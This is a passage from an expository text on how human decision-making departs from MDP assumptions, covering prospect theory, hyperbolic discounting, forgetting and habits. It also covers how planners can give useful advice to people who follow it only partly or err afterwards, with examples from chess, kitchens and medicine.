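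Planning depth varies between people as well as within one person, so a single fixed horizon describes people poorly. In *Shorter planning depth and higher response noise during sequential decision-making* (2023), older adults planned about 0.3 fewer steps ahead than younger ones. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studied faster and more realistic tasks. It compared a standard model that plans over the full horizon with a mixture of planners of different depths, weighted differently from state to state. The mixture correctly predicted 65% of the actions of 52 people crossing a simulated road, compared with 55% for the standard model. For 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway, it predicted 72%, compared with 63%. Some of that gain may come from the mixture's extra flexibility, but the result is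 consistent with those from the laboratory puzzles.

### How people weigh outcomes and probabilities

An MDP multiplies each reward by its probability. Cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, replaces both the reward and the probability. It measures outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what the person has or expects. A €500 bonus can therefore count as a loss to someone who expected €1,000.

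Brihaye, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory*, give the standard formulas. The value of an outcome x is

- v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain
- v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for a loss

The exponent makes each further euro count for a little less, and the factor of 2.25 makes a loss hurt more than twice as much as an equal gain pleases. The weight of a probability p of a gain is

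w(p) = p^0.61 / ( p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61 )^(1/0.61)

People act as if rare events were more likely than they are and near-certain events less likely. In cumulative prospect theory, a 1% chance of a gain gets a weight of about 5.5%, while a 95% chance gets about 79%. These weights come from a probability weighting function whose parameter is estimated at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

When a gamble has several possible gains, the theory weights each one by applying w to the probability of winning at least that much, then subtracting w of the probability of winning more. It is called "cumulative" because it applies w to these combined probabilities. Suppose a ticket has a 10% chance of €100 and a 20% chance of €50. The weight on the €100 is w(0.1) = 0.19. The chance of winning at least €50 is 30%, so the weight on the €50 is w(0.3) − w(0.1) = 0.32 − 0.19 = 0.13. Losses work the same way,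 starting from the worst.

Brihaye and colleagues use the example of two bets. The safe one has a 95% chance of €20 and otherwise pays nothing. The risky one has a 51% chance of a net gain of €50, a 44% chance of losing €5, and a 5% chance of no change. The risky bet has the higher expected value, €23.30 against €19, but most people choose the safe one. Under the theory, the safe bet is worth 0.79 × 20^0.88, or about 11.1. The formulas above give the risky bet about 9.4. (Brihaye and colleagues print 10.19, which does not follow from these parameters but leaves the order the same.)

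The usual methods for solving an MDP fail when it includes such preferences. Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, show that there is no Bellman equation for them. The weight of a total reward depends on the chances of all the better or worse totals, so the value of a state depends on more than what happens from that state onward. The best policy may depend on how much reward the person has already collected, and it may have to be random.

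Randomness can help, as in a choice between two lottery tickets. One has a 50% chance of €50 and the other a 15% chance of €100. Under the formulas, they are worth 13.2 and 13.1. Flipping a coin between them gives a 7.5% chance of €100 and a 25% chance of €50, which is worth 14.6, more than either ticket alone. This is because the flip creates a small chance of the big prize, and people give small chances too much weight. Someone who maximises expected utility could never gain this way, because she values the flip at the average of the two tickets.

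Prospect theory has good support as a description of single choices between gambles with stated odds. Tversky and Kahneman estimated their parameters from 25 graduate students making such choices, and Brihaye and colleagues note that the theory's functions vary between individuals and cultures. Applying the theory to the total reward of a long sequence of decisions is an extrapolation, and the modeler has to decide, for instance, whether the reference point moves after each win.

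### How people discount the future

With a constant discount factor, a two-day wait reduces a reward by the same proportion whether it starts today or next month. Hyperbolic discounting drops this property. The present value of an amount A that arrives after a delay D is

V = A / (1 + kD)

where k measures impatience. The psychologist James Mazur fitted this curve to the choices of pigeons in 1987, and psychologists have since found that it often describes people's choices about money better than a constant γ does.

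With k = 1 per day, €50 now is worth 50 to a person and €100 in two days is worth 100/3, or about 33, so she takes the €50. If both rewards are ten days further away, the €50 is worth 50/11, or about 4.5, and the €100 is worth 100/13, or about 7.7, so she prefers the €100. If she keeps discounting in this way as the dates approach, the two are worth the same when the €50 is one day away, and after that she prefers the €50. Kris Kirby and Richard Herrnstein gave 36 people choices of this kind in 1995, and nearly all of them switched to the smaller, earlier reward as both delays shrank.

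A person who does not carry out the plan she would make today lacks the consistency that working backwards depends on. If an app asks her on Monday whether she wants to train on Friday, she may sincerely say yes and still choose differently when Friday comes.

The curve alone doesn't prove that people will change their minds. Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that someone who is unsure how likely a promised reward is to fall through can have good reason to discount hyperbolically. But each day that passes without the promise failing should make her trust it more, so she would have no reason to abandon the €100 as the date came closer. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter has to ask the same person again later, not just about different delays in one sitting.

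### What people remember and believe

Keeping correct beliefs about a partly hidden state requires a perfect memory. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models a person whose only departure from the ideal is that her memories fade. She applies Bayes' rule to the observations she still remembers, then picks the best action given the resulting belief.

They simulated this in a maze shaped like a T. The agent has to look at an object in a room at the bottom and then go to the matching exit at the top, and it earns more by arriving sooner. At every step it loses each stored sighting of the object with a fixed probability, the forgetting rate. The behaviour that earned most depended on this rate:

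| Forgetting rate | What the agent learned to do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Look once and go straight to the right exit |
| 0.4 | Stay near the object and look repeatedly |
| 0.7 | Set off, forget, and go back to check |
| 1 | Skip the room and guess |

With a forgetting rate of 0.4 per step, the agent has only a 0.6⁵ ≈ 8% chance of remembering a single sighting five steps later, but if it has ten sightings from that time, it has about a 55% chance of remembering at least one. Looking repeatedly is therefore sensible for this agent. An observer who assumed perfect memory would see no reason for the agent to linger, and might conclude that it likes the room.

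The agents were simulated, so the study shows that forgetting can produce this behaviour, but not how often it does so in people. The memory model is also very simple, and Zhu and colleagues doubt that it is rich enough for realistic users.

### Perception, habit and reaction time

People also see the present state imperfectly. Suppose a pedestrian needs four seconds to cross and judges a car's arrival time with a typical error of one second. If she crossed whenever the gap looked longer than four seconds, she would accept a true gap of 3.5 seconds about 31% of the time. She does better to leave a margin, even though she then passes up many safe gaps. Her caution would look excessive when judged against a planner's exact measurements of the car's speed.

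People also take time to act, whereas an MDP applies each action to the state in which the actor chose it. A driver who takes a second to react at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres before braking, and by then the situation has changed. A planner can account for this delay by adding the recent past to the state.

When people have very little time, they may produce a practised response instead of the right one. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* (2023) describes an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which people learned which key to press for each of four symbols. One group practised for 4,000 trials over four days, and the other for about 40 trials. The experimenters then swapped the keys for two of the symbols. When people had to respond quickly, the heavily trained group pressed the old keys more often than the other group.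 The groups did not differ when they had more than 600 milliseconds, so the heavily trained people knew the correct keys but failed to press them when rushed.

People can still control their habits under time pressure. Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, trained 60 people in a sequence of actions and then gave them goals that sometimes agreed with the sequence and sometimes conflicted with it. People used the habit when it agreed with the goal and held it back when it did not.

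### Is it error or economy?

The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths argued in 2020 that much of what looks like error is a good use of limited computation. They call their approach resource-rational analysis. It drops the question of which action is best and asks which way of choosing an action is best, once the time and effort of thinking count as costs:

best procedure = the one with the highest (expected utility of the resulting choice − cost of computing it)

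Suppose that each step has two options, so that looking one step further doubles the number of sequences to consider. Suppose too that the benefit of looking further shrinks, as in this table:

| Steps ahead | Sequences | Average result | Net, if each sequence costs 0.1 | Net, if each costs 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 4 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 8 | 9.0 | 8.2 | 5.8 |
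| 4 | 16 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 3.0 |

If each sequence a person considers carries a penalty of 0.1, she should look three steps ahead, even though looking four steps ahead would give a better result. If time pressure raises the penalty to 0.4, she should look only two steps ahead.

This fits some of the experiments well. The students in Keramati and colleagues' experiment planned less when they had less time, and the players in Eluchans and colleagues' experiment planned as far ahead as each puzzle required. In *Approximate planning in spatial search* (2024), a study of maze search, people who thought longer before their first move also made choices closer to those that maximise expected utility, as we would expect if accuracy takes time.

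The results of Huys and colleagues are harder to explain this way. If people stopped at a large loss because the effort saved was worth the reward given up, they should do it less when they would give up more, and the data gave no sign that they did. Huys and colleagues conclude that stopping is a reflex, though with only about 15 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest shift. A defender can answer that the reflex takes little effort and serves people well outside the laboratory, where large losses seldom have large gains behind them. That may be true, but an account that can always appeal to some unmeasured burden or some other environment risks explaining anything. It is most convincing when it predicts how behaviour will shift as the effort required or the reward at stake changes.

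### What a planner gains from this

Many of these departures are systematic, whether or not they count as errors, and a planner can use that. In the earlier example, one route has a loss of 70 and then a gain of 140. The Boltzmann-rational model, in which worse mistakes are always rarer, predicts that people will most likely choose this route because it is the best one. A model in which people stop looking ahead when they reach a large loss predicts that they will probably avoid it. The two models would give a doctor opposite predictions about a patient who has to get through a painful month of treatment before she feels better.

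The patient who turns down the treatment without thinking it through loses its benefits, whether she was careless or sensibly saving effort. In either case, a planner that assumes she will choose the highest-value action will overvalue every plan that depends on her accepting.

People are hard to predict even though their errors are systematic. A model that predicts 91% of single choices correctly would predict all eight choices in a sequence correctly less than half the time if its errors were independent. The model of van Opheusden and colleagues predicted about 41% of moves in games between people. These figures describe people working without a machine's help. If a machine does some of the searching for them, thinking takes less effort, and on the resource-rational account this should change how far ahead they look.

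## What happens when people follow only some of the advice?

Suppose a novice is playing the small tree, in which going Left at once pays 0.5 and going Right leads to a later choice between payoffs of −1 and +1. On her own she goes Left, and if she reached the later choice she would pick at random. A machine that has solved the MDP suggests going Right both times. She accepts each suggestion with probability α, the adherence level, and otherwise does what she would have done without it.

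With probability 1 − α she rejects the opening suggestion, goes Left and gets 0.5. With probability α she goes Right. At the later choice she gets +1 if she accepts the advice and an average of 0 if she doesn't, so reaching that choice is worth α to her. Her expected return is therefore

(1 − α) × 0.5 + α × α = (1 − α)/2 + α²

If she accepts a quarter of the suggestions, this comes to 0.4375, less than the 0.5 she earns with no help. Dieckow and Murena, who devised the example, point out that the advice only helps if α is above 0.5. Every suggestion is optimal, but she does worse when she accepts the first and rejects the next, because going Right is only worthwhile for someone who will go Right again.

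It also matters when she refuses. Suppose she decides before starting either to follow the machine throughout, with probability 0.25, or to ignore it throughout. She then earns 1 a quarter of the time and 0.5 otherwise, for an average of 0.625. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet note that in any MDP, the expected return of such a person is a weighted average of the returns of the two policies. The planner can therefore recommend the optimal policy whatever α is. Partial adherence becomes a problem when people switch back and forth during the task.

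### A familiar treatment and a new one

In their mixture policy, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet assume that people decide anew at each step whether to follow the advice. They give a five-state example in which even rare refusals do harm.

A doctor starts in State 1 and can move to State 2 or State 3. State 2 represents a new treatment that she is not used to prescribing, and State 3 represents a familiar one. The new treatment brings a reward of 0.1 and the familiar one brings nothing. After either treatment, her next decision leads to State 4, a lasting recovery worth 1 at every step from then on, or to State 5, which is worth 0 forever.

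Without advice, the doctor uses the familiar treatment and follows it up correctly. She would get the follow-up to the new treatment wrong, but this doesn't matter because she never uses it. The machine's advice is to use the new treatment, and it covers the follow-up. Its policy also contains a bad instruction, to go from State 3 to State 5, but she never reaches State 3 if she follows all the advice.

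With γ = 0.5, a recovery that begins two steps from now is worth γ²/(1 − γ) = 0.5. The doctor earns 0.5 alone and 0.55 if she always follows the advice. If she sometimes follows it, the patient recovers only when she accepts the advice at both decisions or at neither. Her expected return is

0.05α + 0.5 × ( α² + (1 − α)² )

When a doctor follows nine in ten of the machine's suggestions (α = 0.9), the patient recovers 82% of the time and the return is 0.455, which is lower than the return for a doctor without the machine. She matches that doctor's return only when α reaches 0.95. Her return is lowest, at about 0.27, when α = 0.475.

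Part of this loss comes from the bad instruction at State 3. If the machine told her to go to State 4 from there, she would fail only by accepting the new treatment and then rejecting the follow-up, and the break-even level would fall to 0.9. Both versions earn 0.55 when she follows them perfectly, so comparing only their returns from the start would show no difference. Value iteration would avoid the mistake because it finds the best action in every state, including states that the optimal policy never visits.

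In this example, the advice gains at most 0.1 from the new treatment, whatever the value of γ, and loses 2α(1 − α) × γ²/(1 − γ) from the recoveries that fail. This loss grows without limit as γ approaches 1, because a lasting recovery becomes worth more and more. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.9, the doctor earns about 98 alone and about 80 with the advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet conclude that for any α strictly between 0 and 1, and any number M, there is an MDP in which the ordinary optimal policy leaves the person at least M worse off than no advice. Correcting the instruction at State 3 halves the loss in the example, but the loss still grows without limit.

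This result concerns the absolute size of the loss. As a share of what the doctor earns alone, the loss in this example never exceeds one half, or 18% when α = 0.9. The theorem also doesn't establish how common such MDPs are.

Mixing two policies can even help. If State 5 is worth 2 per step instead of 0, a doctor with α = 0.5 earns 0.775, more than either policy earns alone, because each policy leads to the better state only from a state it never visits when followed alone. But neither policy is optimal in this version, and refusals cannot improve on advice that is optimal for the MDP.

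### Planning for refusals

The repair is to include the refusals in the model. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet define a second MDP, called the surrogate MDP, in which the machine's action is to recommend something. Recommending action a in state s leads to the next state s′ with probability

P′(s′ | s, a) = α × P(s′ | s, a) + (1 − α) × Σ_b π_base(b | s) × P(s′ | s, b)

The sum runs over the actions b that the person might take on her own. The rewards are averaged in the same way. This is the averaging formula from the robot and the nurse in the doorway, applied to advice. Value iteration then repeats the update

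V(s) = maxₐ [ α × Q(s, a) + (1 − α) × Σ_b π_base(b | s) × Q(s, b) ]

where Q(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The second term is the same whatever the machine recommends, so the best recommendation is still the action with the highest Q. The difference is that the values of later states now allow for the refusals that will happen there.

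For the novice with α = 0.25, the machine recommends Right at the later choice, which is then worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.25. At the start, Right is therefore worth 0.25 and Left is worth 0.5, so the machine recommends Left. She earns 0.5, as she would alone. With α = 0.6, the later choice is worth 0.6, so the machine recommends Right at the start, and she earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.56.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, and separately Dieckow and Murena, prove that advice computed in this way never leaves the person worse off than she would be alone. The machine can always recommend what she would have done anyway, so the best advice must give her at least the return she would get alone. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also show that the return from the best advice never falls as α rises, because a machine advising someone who accepts more often can imitate the effect of a lower α by sometimes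 recommending her usual action.

These guarantees require the planner to know the MDP and the person's baseline policy, but only a lower bound on α. Planning for that lower bound gives the best worst-case return. This holds even if α varies across states and over time in the most harmful way, as long as it never falls below the bound.

However, a bound that is too low makes the advice useless. If the planner assumes α = 0.4 but the novice would accept 90% of its suggestions, it recommends Left and she earns 0.5 instead of the 0.86 she could have earned.

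The same method works when α depends on the state or on the recommendation. For example, a doctor may be more willing to accept a small change in dosage than a large one. An efficient method also exists when the planner knows the baseline policy only approximately, provided that the uncertainty in each state is independent of the others. But some realistic kinds of reluctance are much harder to handle. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that if a person will change her practice in at most k states, even a close approximation of the worst possible outcome is NP-hard to compute, so no efficient method is likely to exist.

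### When can a planner ignore refusals?

Every MDP has an adherence threshold below 1, and the ordinary optimal policy is also the best advice when α is above that threshold. As α falls below it, the best advice changes in a finite number of jumps. The threshold can be very high, so the ordinary optimal policy may be the best advice only when people follow almost all of it. In the five-state example, the threshold is 0.9 when γ = 0.5 and about 0.999 when γ = 0.99.

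Refusals also leave the best advice unchanged when actions don't affect later states. If a doctor sees a series of unrelated patients and makes one decision for each, ignoring the advice for one patient doesn't affect the next. She loses some reward each time she rejects good advice, but this gives no reason to change the recommendations. Where a person's own policy already achieves the optimal value, the planner can recommend what she would do anyway.

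Grand-Clément and Pauphilet simulated two problems from the research literature, both with γ = 0.99, to see how much refusals matter between these cases. In one, a worker decides at each step whether to repair a machine. The machine earns 20 per step while it runs, less during repairs, and nothing when it is broken. The optimal policy is to repair it once it has deteriorated to a certain point. If the worker never repairs it on his own initiative, advice that ignores his refusals loses up to 13.34% of the return that the best advice for the same α would earn. There is no loss when α is at least 0.88. If the worker repairs the machine once it has broken, the largest loss is 4.01%, and the loss is at most about 0.5% when α is above 0.35.

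The other problem is a simplified model of medical treatment. A patient can be in one of five states of health or dead, and higher doses bring less reward because they are more invasive. The optimal policy gives a low dose in the two healthiest states and a high dose in the other three. The results depended heavily on what happened when nobody followed the advice:

| Dose without the advice | Largest loss from ignoring refusals | Ordinary advice is still best when α is at least |
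|---|---|---|
| Always low | 6.52% | 0.82 |
| Always medium | 0.97% | 0.51 |
| Always high | Close to 0% | 0.20 |

A patient who takes a high dose when he ignores the advice is still safe, so a plan can rely on him getting good treatment later, but a patient who takes a low dose instead is in danger whenever he is seriously ill. Before adjusting the advice, a designer therefore needs to know what people do when they refuse it, as well as how often they refuse. These results come from simulations of simplified problems, and the percentages would be different for a real factory or hospital.

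Dieckow and Murena simulated a different kind of refusal. Their users crossed a grid to reach a target worth 1, losing 0.01 at each step. Some landmarks attracted them and others repelled them, so they could wander when they ignored the advice. Across 20 random sets of preferences, advice adapted to the user earned more on average than advice that was optimal for the task, and its results varied less. The advantage was largest when α was low. The adapted advice did worst when the assistant greatly overestimated α. We would expect this error to be dangerous, since only a lower bound on α protects the user.

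### Learning how often someone follows advice

A planner rarely has the value of α beforehand but can estimate it from the person's responses. In *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations*, Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos (2023) use the fraction of suggestions the person has followed, so 14 out of 20 gives an estimate of 0.7. They combine this estimate with Q-learning, a method that learns the value of each action from experience without needing the transition probabilities. They prove that the estimated values converge to the optimal ones.

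In tests on simulated stock orders in a shop and on the machine-repair problem, the method earned more than both ordinary Q-learning and the person's own policy when the true α was 0.7. When α was below 0.5, it was only slightly better than the person's own policy, probably because advice that people usually ignore has little influence.

The method requires that the person, acting alone, would take a single known action in each state. Even then, counting how often her actions match the advice can overestimate α. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet note that when the machine recommends what the person was going to do anyway, nobody can tell whether she followed the advice. Suppose the true α is 0.4 and the advice matches her own plans half the time. If the planner counts every match as a success, its estimate will be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. It could count only the occasions when the advice differed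 from her plans, but a cautious planner rarely gives such advice. In the small tree, a planner that starts by assuming α = 0.4 recommends Left. The novice goes Left anyway and the task ends, so the planner gets no evidence that she would have accepted better advice.

One way out is to begin with too much optimism. The algorithm in *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (2023) starts from an estimate of α = 1, recommends the best policy for that estimate, observes a whole run of the task, and revises the estimate. In the small tree it would begin by recommending Right, and the novice's refusals would bring the estimate down. The study proves a limit on how many times the algorithm can give advice that falls short of the best by more than ε. Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, the limit is

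H² × S² × A / ε²

where H is the number of steps in a run, S the number of states and A the number of actions. With 10 steps, 20 states, 3 actions and ε = 0.1, this comes to 12 million runs. The algorithm may learn much faster in practice, but the theorem alone gives no assurance that it will learn before the person loses patience.

Dieckow and Murena's assistant learns α and the baseline policy together. It keeps a probability for each possible kind of user. At every step it draws several users from these probabilities, works out the best advice for each, and picks one of these suggestions. It then updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, using the mixture policy to calculate how likely each kind of user was to respond as this one did.

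For example, suppose the novice has reached the later choice, and the assistant assigns equal probability to her α being 0.2 or 0.8. It suggests Right. If she goes Right, the probability that α is 0.8 rises only to 60%, because she might have picked Right by chance. If she goes Left, that probability falls to 20%.

In simulations with α at or below 0.3, this assistant did much better than one that always gave task-optimal advice, and as well as one that knew the user from the start. When the user moved at random, it did about as well as the task-optimal assistant. The main drawback is computation, since the assistant may have to solve a new planning problem at each step. No real people took part, so the experiments don't show whether human refusals are regular enough for the assistant to learn from.

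### When refusals depend on the advice

A fixed α implies that people are as likely to accept a terrible suggestion as an excellent one. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2023) uses a more plausible model, in which the person first thinks of an action of her own and then compares it with the suggestion. Her choice between the two is Boltzmann-rational, so the better the suggestion looks to her, the more likely she is to accept it. If she misunderstands the problem, she may repeatedly reject good advice.

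The assistant infers the person's goal and biases from how she responds to its suggestions. It also takes into account what each suggestion would reveal, because her response to a suggestion that everyone would accept gives no information about her. In simulations of planning a day trip and managing stock, people with this assistant did better than they would have if a machine had first asked about their goals and then taken over. An assistant that inferred biases also did better than one that didn't.

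People may also choose something between the recommended action and their usual one. For example, a heating system might suggest 19 degrees, and a resident who usually chooses 22 might set it to 20. A mixture of the recommended and habitual policies cannot produce this action, because it would choose either 19 or 22. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) allows for it by giving a probability to every action the person might take, given the recommendation and the situation. This covers almost any response, but the planner must estimate many more numbers than a single α.

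Adherence may also change over time, partly because of the advice itself. In one of Dieckow and Murena's simulations, the user's willingness to accept suggestions declined exponentially, and an assistant that was allowed to say nothing learned to save its suggestions for critical moments. *When not to help* (2025) studies a similar choice with advice that is always correct. If a person follows the advice with probability α and would be right on her own with probability p, the advice raises her chance of being right by α × (1 − p). With α = 0.6, that is 3 percentage points on an easy decision where p = 0.95, and 30 points on a hard one where p = 0.5. If each suggestion uses some of her attention, the machine should not advise her on the easy decision.

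Grand-Clément and Pauphilet doubt that planners can fully model how advice changes trust. They expect the calculation to be intractable for problems with many steps, and warn that a planner with the wrong theory of why people refuse advice could make mistakes. They cite work by Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan showing that trust can be complicated even with a single yes-or-no decision. A doctor finds out whether the machine was right to recommend a biopsy only if she performs it, so even a perfectly rational doctor may never learn how accurate the machine is, and may keep overruling it from time to time indefinitely.

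### Why people override advice

People often refuse advice outside the laboratory. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite the World Health Organization's finding that long-term adherence to treatment for chronic illness can be as low as 50%. They also describe a field experiment, published by Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha in 2020, at a company that sells replacement car parts. Merchants there overrode a data-driven tool's recommendations 71% of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.77%.

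But overriding the tool increased profitability for products whose sales were at the growth stage and reduced it for products in decline. This suggests that the merchants had knowledge that the tool lacked when it had little sales history to work with. Karel van Donselaar and colleagues, whom Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also cite, concluded in 2010 that letting store managers adjust stock orders may raise profits for the same reason.

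A planner that treats refusals as random will be wrong about people like these. For example, a navigation app might recommend a shortcut that saves ten minutes on 90 trips out of 100 but is flooded on the other 10 and adds an hour. The app has no data on the floods.

| What the driver does | α | Average time saved per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the app | 1 | 3 minutes |
| Ignores it at random on 10% of trips | 0.9 | 2.7 minutes |
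| Ignores it when she sees a flood | 0.9 | 9 minutes |

The last two drivers have the same α, so an app that only counts refusals cannot tell them apart. If it persuaded the driver who watches for floods to trust it completely, she would lose six minutes per trip. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet suggest that trying to increase compliance is always beneficial, since the return from the best advice never falls as α rises. That conclusion depends on the planner having the right model of the world and the same goal as the person. Recording trip times as well, including for trips on which the driver ignored the app, could reveal a mistake in the app's model.

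People and planners may also want different things. In a 2022 paper, Jiankun Sun and colleagues studied an algorithm that recommended box sizes in Alibaba's warehouses. The algorithm didn't consider whether items could be folded or compressed, so workers sometimes fitted an order into a smaller box than recommended. At other times they took a larger box, perhaps because it was easier to pack.

Sun and colleagues then changed the recommendations that workers had more than a 50% chance of overriding. Refusals fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. This is good evidence from a real workplace that adjusting advice to people's behaviour can help, although the adjustment was a special rule for boxes, not the solution to a surrogate MDP. The right fix also depends on why the worker refused. It is better to give the algorithm data on which items fold if he refused because he could fold a coat into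 a smaller box. But if he took a larger box to save himself trouble, the company has to decide how much his effort should count in the reward.

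## What happens when people take the advice and then make mistakes?

Suppose the novice in the small tree accepts every suggestion, but the machine can make only one. It suggests going Right at the start, because Right is optimal. She follows the advice, then makes the later choice alone, picking at random between −1 and +1. Right is therefore worth 0 to her on average, whereas Left would have given her 0.5.

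### Two values for one action

The machine used the value that Right has for an optimal player. An action's value under optimal continuation, Q∗(s, a), is the expected value of r(s, a, s′) + γV∗(s′). Its value under the human policy, Qᴴ(s, a), replaces V∗ with the human value function Vᴴ. At the start of the tree, Left has a value of 0.5 on both measures, but Right has a Q∗ of 1 and a Qᴴ of 0. The surrogate MDP accounts for refusals but assumes that the machine will keep giving advice at every step. When the advice stops, Qᴴ is the correct value.

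People don't always choose the action with the highest Qᴴ, and this leaves room to help them. Narayanan and colleagues measure the benefit of replacing a person's next action with action a as

Δ(s, a) = Qᴴ(s, a) − Vᴴ(s)

The gain from a suggestion is how much better she would do, on average, if the machine made this one choice and she made all the others. At the later choice in the tree, Right has a gain of 1. At the start, the best single suggestion is Left, which she was going to choose anyway, so the gain is 0.

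If the machine may step in once per game, it should do so in the state where the gain is largest and choose the action with the highest Qᴴ. Finding that state is hard because later states aren't known in advance. A gain of 5 percentage points now may be worth passing up if a gain of 10 is likely later. This is an optimal stopping problem, which Narayanan and colleagues leave for future work.

### Learning the human value function from chess games

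Narayanan and colleagues tested the idea on chess. The website Lichess has records of billions of games between people of every strength. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, so the value of a position is the player's expected score.

They trained a neural network on 256 million positions from these games. They used behavioural cloning, which trains a model on records of human actions to predict what a person would do next. The network takes the player's rating as an input and outputs the probability of each move and the expected result of the game, which serve as estimates of the human policy and the human value function. The study used Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, for optimal play.

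The first test used 500,000 positions from real games, 100,000 at each of five ratings from 800 to 2400. In each position, the study compared the move the person had played, Stockfish's move, and the move with the highest human value. The network then finished the game 64 times, playing both sides at the person's rating. The human-value move scored over 2 percentage points better than Stockfish's move for players rated 800, and about 0.3 points better for players rated 2400. The advantage shrinks because strong players are closer to optimal, so Vᴴ is closer to V∗.

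These effects come from changing one move at a random point in a game, so we wouldn't expect them to be large. The test also favours the human-value move, because the same network chose the move and played out the games. If the network predicts people's moves incorrectly, the simulated games will contain the same errors.

In a second simulation, the machine could step in several times per game, whenever the expected improvement passed a threshold. The human-value moves did better than Stockfish's when the machine stepped in rarely, and worse when it stepped in often. For players rated 800, the human-value moves stayed ahead until the machine was making about half the moves, but for players rated 2400, only until it was making about 5% of them.

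The small tree shows why there is a crossover. Suppose the machine will make the later choice with probability q. Choosing Right at the start is worth q, because the machine gets +1 at the later choice and the novice gets 0 on average. Qᴴ gives Right a value of 0 whatever q is. When q is above 0.5, the machine that assumes optimal play gives better advice, even though its assumption is false. The correct value depends on the mixture of human and machine choices, which depends on the policy the machine is trying to find. Narayanan and colleagues use Qᴴ as an approximation, which is reasonable when help is rare.

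### Twenty players and 600 games

The study tested people on 100 positions where the network predicted that the human-value move would beat both Stockfish's move and the person's likely move by at least 20 percentage points. It could not use random positions because differences of 0.3 to 2.5 points might take tens of thousands of games to detect.

Twenty players from local chess clubs each played 30 games, 10 for each kind of move. The software made the move first, so players could not refuse it. They then played on against the network, set to the rating of the position, with three minutes each plus two seconds per move.

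Players rated below 2000 did significantly better after the human-value move than after either of the others. In the weakest group, rated 800 to 1600, the difference was more than 35 percentage points. The strongest group, rated 2000 to 2400, did equally well after the human-value move and Stockfish's.

This is good evidence that optimal moves can hurt weaker players, sometimes badly. We can't infer from it how much they would gain in ordinary games, because the study chose positions with a large predicted gain. The prediction failed for the strongest players. There were only seven of them, but the network probably underestimated how well they would handle the positions Stockfish prefers. Earlier research had found strong players harder to imitate, and choosing positions by their predicted gain tends to select those where the prediction is too high.

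### One rule to remember

Few activities leave 256 million records, so a machine will usually have to help people without such a detailed model. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2025), in *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, gave people one short tip that they could apply throughout a task.

Their algorithm starts with records of people doing the task unaided. For each candidate tip, it finds the decisions where the tip would apply and adds up how much higher Q∗ would have been if the person had followed it. A tip scores well if it corrects a common mistake that lowers Q∗ a lot. Narayanan and colleagues criticise the method because a score based on Q∗ assumes optimal play after each corrected decision.

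The task was a game in which players assign kitchen staff to chop, cook and plate four burgers in as few steps as possible. With a full staff of three, the optimum is 20 steps. In a harder version, the chef leaves after two rounds, and players must manage four more rounds with a sous-chef and a server. The optimum is then 34 steps. The server takes 12 steps to cook a burger and the sous-chef takes 8, so players are reluctant to let the server cook. But if the sous-chef cooked all four, the cooking alone would take 32 steps, and chopping beforehand and plating afterward would push the total past 34. The algorithm's tip was "Server should cook twice".

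The main experiment had 1,317 players in the full kitchen and 1,011 in the harder version. Each player got the algorithm's tip, one of two other tips, or no tip. In the full kitchen, the algorithm's tip was that the chef should never plate, and 35% of the players who saw it reached the optimum in the last round, compared with 24–29% in the other groups. In the harder version, 19% of players with the algorithm's tip did so, compared with less than 1% of the others. Players without a tip needed four rounds to reach the level that players with the algorithm's tip reached in their first.

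Another tip, "Sous-chef should plate twice", is also part of the optimal policy, yet players who saw it did worse than players who saw no tip. Bastani and colleagues think that players could not fit it into the rest of their plan. The tip concerns the end of the game, and it helps only if the server has done enough cooking to free the sous-chef. By contrast, the tip that players most often recommended, "Server should cook once", was wrong but still helped.

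Increasing compliance did little to improve performance. In a follow-up with 1,496 people, paying players to follow the algorithm's tip raised compliance in the last round by 18% but saved only 0.4 steps. Combining payment with a message that successful players had followed the tip raised compliance by 13% and saved 0.01 steps. A planner that models only refusals would have predicted a larger improvement, since it assumes that people who accept one piece of advice will get the next one too.

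### Fewer actions to choose from

A machine can also limit the mistakes people can make. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that removes the worst actions and lets the person choose among the rest.

An AI agent scores every action, and the system rescales the scores so that the best is 1 and the worst is 0. The person may take any action whose score is within ε of the best. If four actions score 1, 0.95, 0.7 and 0, then ε = 0.1 allows the first two and ε = 0.4 allows the first three. The person can choose freely when ε = 1 but must take the top-scoring action when ε = 0.

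The system finds the best ε by trial. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, has people do the task with an ε from the middle of each, drops the intervals with clearly worse results, and splits the others in half. Straitouri and colleagues prove that adding a small random bonus to the score of every action except the best prevents a slight change in ε from causing a sudden jump in the average return. This allows the search to drop a whole interval after testing one point.

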